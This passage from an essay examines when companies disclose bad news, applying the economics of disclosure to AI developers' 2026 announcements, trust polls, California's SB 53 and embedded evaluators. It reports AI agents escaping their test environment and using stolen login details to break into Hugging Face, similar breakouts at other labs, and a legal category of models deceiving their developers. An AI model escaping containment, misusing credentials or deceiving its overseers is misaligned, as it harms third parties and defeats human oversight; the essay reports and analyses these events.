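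The models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game. Senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Unless receivers got repeated feedback on how they had done, many were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

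The senders seem to have understood this. Their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. In the apple market, buyers who ignored the possibility of withholding would pay for 50 apples whenever a box had no label, so every seller with fewer than 50 would leave the box unlabeled.

Someone who buys a box of apples every week soon learns from experience what a missing label means. People rarely get that kind of feedback about hidden dangers, because the danger may take years to appear and many secrets never come out. For most companies, S is therefore probably well below what the unravelling argument predicts. Regulators and professional investors may be harder to fool, because they see many companies' disclosures.

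### What managers do

Managers do seem to delay bad news on average, as Kothari, Shu and Wysocki concluded in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009). If managers release good news at once but let bad news accumulate for as long as they can, each bad announcement will contain more news than each good one, and share prices should react more strongly to it. The paper found that pattern. According to an unsigned review, *The Effect of News*, the paper studied changes in dividends and managers' earnings forecasts, and tested four other explanations for the pattern.

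The review also reports that the difference between reactions to good and bad news shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stops companies from telling favoured investors first. This fits the explanation, because when managers can no longer leak good news privately, announcing it has more effect. But share prices are indirect evidence of what managers knew. The study also concerns news that eventually came out, so it shows delay rather than permanent concealment. This was ordinary business news, such as dividend cuts, which does not put anyone in danger.

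Claeys and Opgenhaffen interviewed 25 Belgian crisis communication specialists in 2015 for *Why practitioners do (not) apply crisis communication theory in practice*, 12 working inside organisations and 13 for consultancies. All 25 accepted the value of stealing thunder in theory, but many would not do it automatically. Their reasons correspond closely to the terms of the disclosure condition.

Much of the disagreement was about p. Some thought people would find out anyway, so a company might as well speak first. But the usual approach was to solve the problem internally and hope it never became public. Consultants said managers were hard to persuade to disclose because they hoped the issue would stay hidden or insisted that successful examples of disclosure did not apply to them.

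Others worried about D. Early in a crisis a company often knows little, and a statement that it later has to correct may do more damage. Lawyers feared that early candour would count against the company in court, and about half of the consultants said they often clashed with the lawyers. One consultant replied that the company would probably no longer exist when the case came to court in two years. That is an argument about d, since it gives little weight to a lawsuit that the company may not survive to fight.

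Some of this reluctance is harmless. One manager asked why a company should publicize a defect it had found before the product reached the shops. Several specialists said a company has to admit to problems that hurt people, but they would "let sleeping dogs lie" with smaller ones.

As a compromise, one consultant recommended drafting a statement that the company knows of the problem and is dealing with it, watching the press and social media, and publishing the statement only if the news breaks. The company avoids D if the problem stays secret. But Claeys and Opgenhaffen argue that a company that waits for the first rumours has already lost the advantage of disclosing first. The prepared statement would also confirm that the company had known, the fact most likely to raise L.

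### Confessing when nobody is about to find out

Companies that follow this advice disclose mainly when exposure is close, which may be when confessing earns the least trust. *Applicants with a Tarnished Past*, the experiment by Krylova and colleagues, found that participants trusted job applicants more if they confessed when discovery was unlikely. But the less trusted applicants had also blamed others, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra trust came from the low risk of discovery. Confessing first was also only "somewhat more effective" than apologising after an accusation.

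If people do give more credit for an unforced confession, D is smaller when p is small, but it may still be too large for the company to gain by disclosing. Suppose the extra credit reduced what the heater company loses by disclosing from $10 million to $8 million. Disclosure would then pay when the chance of exposure was above 57% instead of 71%, but the credit is available only when that chance is low. At a 10% chance, the loss from disclosing would have to be below $1.4 million for disclosure to pay.

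The extra trust also did not make participants more willing to hire the applicants, perhaps because an employer can believe a candid applicant and still prefer someone with a clean record. For a company, D consists largely of lost sales and legal costs, and a confession that customers admire may do little to reduce either.

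## What AI developers have disclosed and how far the public trusts them

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced bad news about their own models, and employees and journalists have exposed information that OpenAI had kept private. Pollsters have asked how much people trust AI companies, but not at times that would show how trust changed after any one of these events.

### Bad news that developers announced themselves

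In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies tested for invented facts and for misalignment, meaning that a model does not do what its builders want. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic concluded OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, although two other OpenAI models were more vulnerable in simulated misuse.

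Anthropic could have left its own models out of the comparison, so this was a real admission, but it probably did the company little harm. The overall results were mixed, and outside researchers could have run similar tests because the models were publicly available.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI development (Chan, 2026). The next month, OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But it could hardly have counted on keeping the attack secret, since Hugging Face might have traced it independently.

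In September, OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The announcement is a warning, but customers also learn from it how capable the model is.

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December 2026 is harder to classify. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government went public before they did, when the National Security Agency issued a warning on 2 December. Three days later, the companies confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses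 behind the warning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have a good reason to withhold the methods, which could help attackers before anyone has replaced the weak cryptography. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

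Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected any system in use, so the details were safer to publish. When a finding does put systems in use at risk, a developer can safely disclose less. If people give little credit for vague confessions, as Nguyen and colleagues found, developers may get the least credit for their most important disclosures.

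The December statement is more like a health authority's warning about a vaccine than a manufacturer's admission of a fault in its own product, because neither company invented the mathematics that contains the weaknesses. The companies also said without qualification that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". If that proves wrong, the British vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests they will lose more trust than if they had expressed some doubt.

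### What journalists and employees exposed

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from mentioning that the agreement existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. This made his denial harder to believe, though it does not prove that he had read the relevant passages. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promise.

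In October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had done.

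The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

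Neither case revealed a particular danger that OpenAI had hidden, and it is unclear from the public facts who is right about the dismissals. Both cases matter mainly because they affect the chance of exposure. Dyck and colleagues found that employees were among those most likely to expose corporate fraud. If employees fear losing their shares or their jobs, secrets are less likely to come out, and the company has less reason to disclose them first.

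### What the 2026 surveys asked

The best survey is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), for which Pew questioned 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively. It had asked the same questions in August 2024.

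| Confidence | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Some | 24% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Confidence in companies hardly changed, while confidence in the government fell. Meanwhile, more people used the companies' products. In 2024, 33% of adults said they had used an AI chatbot at least once, and in 2026, 49% said they used one. As with Facebook, people have used the products despite low trust.

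CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). CNBC published the results on 13 August 2026. For each of nine technology executives, at least 65% of respondents said they did not trust him. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists the share who trusted each executive.

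| Executive | Company | Trust him |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Distrust extends to businesses that merely use AI. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expressed distrust when asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?"

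In December 2025, YouGov found that only 18% of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and that no business sector had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that, in a later YouGov poll about the developers, three in five Britons said they were not fans of the AI giants. The two polls cannot show whether trust fell, because disliking a company is not quite the same as distrusting it.

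### Whether disclosure or exposure changed trust

None of these polls shows a change after a particular disclosure or exposure. Pew's first survey came three months after the reports about OpenAI's exit terms, and its second came five months before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. CNBC's poll came a few weeks after that news, but without an earlier poll with the same question, we can't tell whether the news affected the answers.

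Trust in AI was already falling. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*. A further fall after July would therefore not prove that the break-in reduced trust.

Researchers could do better by asking the same questions several times before an event and again soon after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins such a series. It asked about 1,300 Americans its main questions about AI in February and March 2026, and a similar number in June and July. More waves would show whether attitudes departed from their earlier trend after a disclosure, but if several events happened in the same months, they would not show which one caused the change.

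There is also no sign that the public places more trust in developers who are more outspoken about risk. According to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that their product could destroy humanity. Yet Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, scored seven points below Altman and five below Zuckerberg, whose company a jury had found liable in March for concealing child exploitation.

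Fame could explain this ranking just as well as candour. Altman's 31% trust and 69% distrust add up to 100%, as do the published figures for several other executives, so participants apparently could not answer "don't know". Anyone who had never heard of Amodei probably chose "don't trust". In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults used OpenAI's ChatGPT and 6% used Anthropic's Claude. A fairer test would include only people who recognise the executives and know roughly what each has said about the dangers of AI.

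People can also believe a warning without trusting the company that gives it. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was surely sincere when he proposed new AI rules in September but noted that the rules would be good for Amodei's business.

### What large companies say about AI risks

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined how many large companies acknowledge AI risks. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and collected 539 of their public documents, including an annual report from each company. They used a language model to help check these documents for 24 kinds of AI risk, such as discrimination, fraud and misalignment, and a person reviewed every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

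Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk and 32 acknowledged none. To estimate the figure for the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each company in the random sample nine times. Their result implies that about 35 of those 100 companies acknowledged a risk:

(68 + 9 × 35) / 1,000 ≈ 38%

The other 62% acknowledged none, with a plausible range from 54% to 70%.

Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe 272 experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. Among the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI, and of these, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of companies racing to build AI at the expense of safety.

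These omissions do not prove concealment, because a company may not have considered a risk or may think it does not apply. At least three of the largest 100 companies must also have reported a precaution without acknowledging any risk, since 71 reported a precaution and only 68 acknowledged a risk.

Saeri and colleagues also argue that companies which disclose AI risks "gain little credit for it, and may even invite criticism", but they did not measure how anyone reacted. A study by Jiang and colleagues provides some evidence against this claim, since it found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have been rewarding candour, or they may just have been less surprised.

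### Company filings before and after 1,901 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies had disclosed a type of risk before it caused harm. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers used language models to sort 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same 24 kinds of risk. A human coder checked samples and largely agreed with the models. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

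| Risk type disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| no | yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| yes | no | 7 | 0.4% |
| no | no | 950 | 50.0% |

For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk and did so again in its next annual report. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after.

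When a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases. In their filings, companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. They may have announced others elsewhere, such as on their websites, but the researchers did not count those announcements.

Companies had made no matching disclosure for 50% of incidents. This is a cautious estimate of what they leave out, because even a general sentence about a type of risk counted as disclosure. The share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

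Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who bore the harm. They disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money. This conclusion matches the share-price studies, in which companies that harmed outsiders suffered little or no reputational penalty.

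Neither study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company was publicly listed. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the second study except Alphabet. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Axios. Once listed, they would have to describe their material risks in filings that carry legal liability for misstatements, and researchers could compare those filings with later incidents in the same way.

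## Candour about catastrophic AI risks that cannot be verified

Discrimination and fraud have happened often enough for outsiders to judge what a company says about them. No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that developers warn about, and even a good outcome may not show who was right. Suppose a developer privately puts the chance of catastrophe from its next model at 10% but tells the public it is 0.1%, and an observer thinks the two figures equally likely to be correct. If no catastrophe follows, the observer should still give the 10% figure a chance of

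0.90 / (0.90 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

The developer's honesty can therefore become known only in some other way, if at all. The disclosure condition compares the loss from speaking now with the discounted chance of a larger loss later. For an AI developer, the result depends on what might later become public.

### Harm, estimates and conduct

The prospect of a catastrophe probably gives a developer very little reason for candour. The condition counts only the extra loss from having hidden the danger, and a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt loses everything whether or not it warned anyone. In the worst cases, no court or customer would be left to punish it. A warning might help prevent the catastrophe and so save the company, but that motive does not depend on being found out.

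A company's private estimate of a risk can become public even when no harm has occurred. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Researchers worry about this pace because it could leave little time to check each new model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. The evaluator METR read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and published this in November. The difference between the public and private versions was small, but an outsider had revealed it within about three months.

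Conduct is the easiest to check. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. The accusation may be wrong, but outsiders could make it only because OpenAI had put its promise in writing.

| What comes out | Example from 2026 | What outsiders learn | What they still don't know |
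|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | what a model can do | what the company had expected |
| Private estimate | Anthropic's figure for its research speed-up | what the company believed | whether it was right |
| Conduct | alleged missing safeguards at OpenAI | whether the company kept its word | how dangerous the model is |

### Exposure through the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to CalMatters (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California can therefore penalise a false reassurance before anyone is harmed, whereas most private lawsuits require that someone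 has already been harmed.

A developer that stays silent makes no false statement, but it must still send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. By default, it must do so every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Customers won't see these summaries, because the bill's text (LegiScan, *CA SB53*) exempts them from public records law, along with incident reports and whistle-blowers' reports. Officials may pass the incident and whistle-blower reports to the legislature or the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, Fisher Phillips reports. The law therefore informs the government much more than the public.

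Employees could fill part of that gap. LawAI notes that SB 53 protects staff who report violations, including false statements about catastrophic risk. But Tech Policy Press objects that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who read an alarming estimate might not be covered. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason, may also have made staff more cautious.

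The duty to report incidents has a high threshold too. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI explains that only one of the law's four kinds of incident could have applied. That kind requires a model to deceive its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

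OpenAI announced the attack anyway. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They may have expected less blame for a problem that competitors shared, or they may have only then started looking for breakouts.

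AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as rules under which developers report privately to regulators. Private reporting again raises officials' chance of discovering a false reassurance more than the public's.

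*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the power to check. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. After the Hugging Face case, that seems to be the most obvious improvement to make.

Lawsuits and share sales could reveal more. A state suing an AI developer over a false statement could demand its internal documents, as New Mexico did with Meta. Securities filings may raise the penalty for understating risk more than they raise the chance of exposure, because companies tend to lose far more reputation for misleading investors than for harming outsiders. A developer that sold shares while understating its own estimate of catastrophic risk would have misled its investors, even if most of the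 people in danger had no dealings with the company. No such case has yet shown how investors would react.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Assessors can see evidence that is not published and tell the public what they conclude from it.

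METR's investigation that autumn shows both what this can reveal and its limits. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

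Readers could not check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to identify which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy, though a company with something to hide could also use it.

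OpenAI's programme, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower. It admits METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce describes the terms of its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

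The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, because a developer will usually encounter a new danger in a model it has not yet released. Transluce makes the board more likely to learn of such a danger but barely changes the chance that the public will.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can publicly explain the limits on its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes one of these limits. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who are worried about their employer are probably the least likely to talk under that rule. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports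 that researchers at the safety group Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

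Even weak access may put pressure on a developer, because it makes refusals visible. Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders currently can't distinguish a company that manages AI risks well without saying so from one that doesn't manage them. As long as most companies say nothing, silence arouses little suspicion. Transluce, however, will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI declined to show it. People judged visible refusals harshly in the experiments on withheld personal information, and regulators and investors may do the same here.

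### The cost of exposure

SB 53's fines are too small to change a developer's decision by themselves. If publishing a frightening estimate would cost a developer $10 million in lost business, concealing it would be cheaper even if exposure and a single $1 million fine were certain. Most of the penalty needed to deter concealment would have to come from lost trust, lawsuits or new regulation.

Results from the trust game suggest that a developer would lose more trust by lying than by staying silent. If it called a catastrophe impossible while its staff discussed a 5% chance, people could feel betrayed, as they did after Britain's reassurances about beef. But a company seldom has just one estimate. Anthropic's staff, for example, had no consensus on how much of their faster progress came from AI. A leaked figure might be one researcher's guess. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing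 the range of views among their staff.

The penalty may also seem remote. A chief executive who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has little reason to fear a lawsuit that would take ten years. But METR's work suggests that a company's estimates can become public within months, long before anyone knows whether they were right.

### Why a warning may earn little credit

Stealing thunder usually means admitting to something that others can confirm, which they cannot do with a warning about catastrophe. Such a warning can also make the company look good, since a model dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be very capable.

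ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a September Associated Press story, links the warnings to the midterm elections and to both companies' plans to sell shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of unproven threats draws attention away from existing ones, such as the military use of AI. President Donald Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

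In reply, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's long record weakens the suspicion that it invented its concern for the sake of the share sale, though a company can also want regulation for commercial reasons over many years.

METR's findings are a better reply because they allow a comparison of what a company says with what it believes. If Anthropic were exaggerating, its private documents should be less alarming than its public ones, but on the pace of research they were slightly more alarming. The comparison covers only that pace, however, and does not show whether Anthropic is right about where it will lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's findings should not have surprised anyone, because people with inside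 information had been saying all along that the situation was grim. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

People may also believe a warning and simply become more afraid. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares Anthropic's chief executive with airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s they avoided even pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work, because these could make people think of crashes. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

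The comparison is weaker than it looks because Pan Am was reassuring passengers, so its story is a better warning against reassurance than against candour. Airlines also kept danger out of their advertisements, but the law required them to explain it on board. Gioino cites polls in which Americans had become more negative about AI, but Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, and the polls are consistent with both explanations.

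Fear and distrust are also different reactions. If an AI warning has the same effect as the unfavourable vaccine facts, a developer could both lose customers and gain credibility, though probably less than a health authority would, because the developer is warning about its own product.

### Actions that cost something

Anyone can issue a warning, so it becomes more believable when the company also does something that would not be worthwhile if it were insincere. Economists call this a costly signal. It works when

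net cost if sincere < gain from being believed < net cost if insincere

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from being believed about a danger, and pausing training would cost $80 million. If it expects the pause to avert $40 million of losses, its net cost is $40 million, which is less than the gain, so the pause is worthwhile. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would expect to pay the full $80 million, so it would rather keep training.

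OpenAI's pauses are the clearest candidates for evidence of sincerity. Besides the pause in training, OpenAI said it had stopped some internal work on its Astra model over security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The strength of this evidence depends on how long the pauses lasted and what else OpenAI could have done with its computers. Outsiders would need an assessor to confirm both. OpenAI also said it had discussed pausing with Anthropic and Google. Each company would give up less in a joint pause, since none would fall behind the others, so a joint pause would be weaker evidence of any one company's sincerity even if it did more for safety.

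Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is a large sum, but it is only an expectation, and Accenture may earn some of its share back by selling evaluations. Letting METR publish an unwelcome conclusion cost less money and is arguably more convincing, because a company that knew its public statements were false would have had much more to fear from letting METR publish.

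### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when an AI developer discloses, hides or plays down a catastrophic risk. The evidence on developers mostly concerns how likely they are to be exposed, and it comes from laws, assessors' terms and a few incidents. Conclusions about how much trust developers would gain or lose rest on analogies with vaccines, beef, job applicants and false accounts.

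The experiment would be cheap. Four groups could read about a fictional developer whose staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%. In the first version, the company announces the estimate. In the second, it also pauses training. In the third, a former employee reveals the estimate after the company has stayed silent, and in the fourth, after the company has called the risk negligible. A fifth group would read about the company without the estimate. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two. They should measure fear, trust and willingness to use the product separately, because a warning could easily raise fear and trust but lower willingness to use the product.
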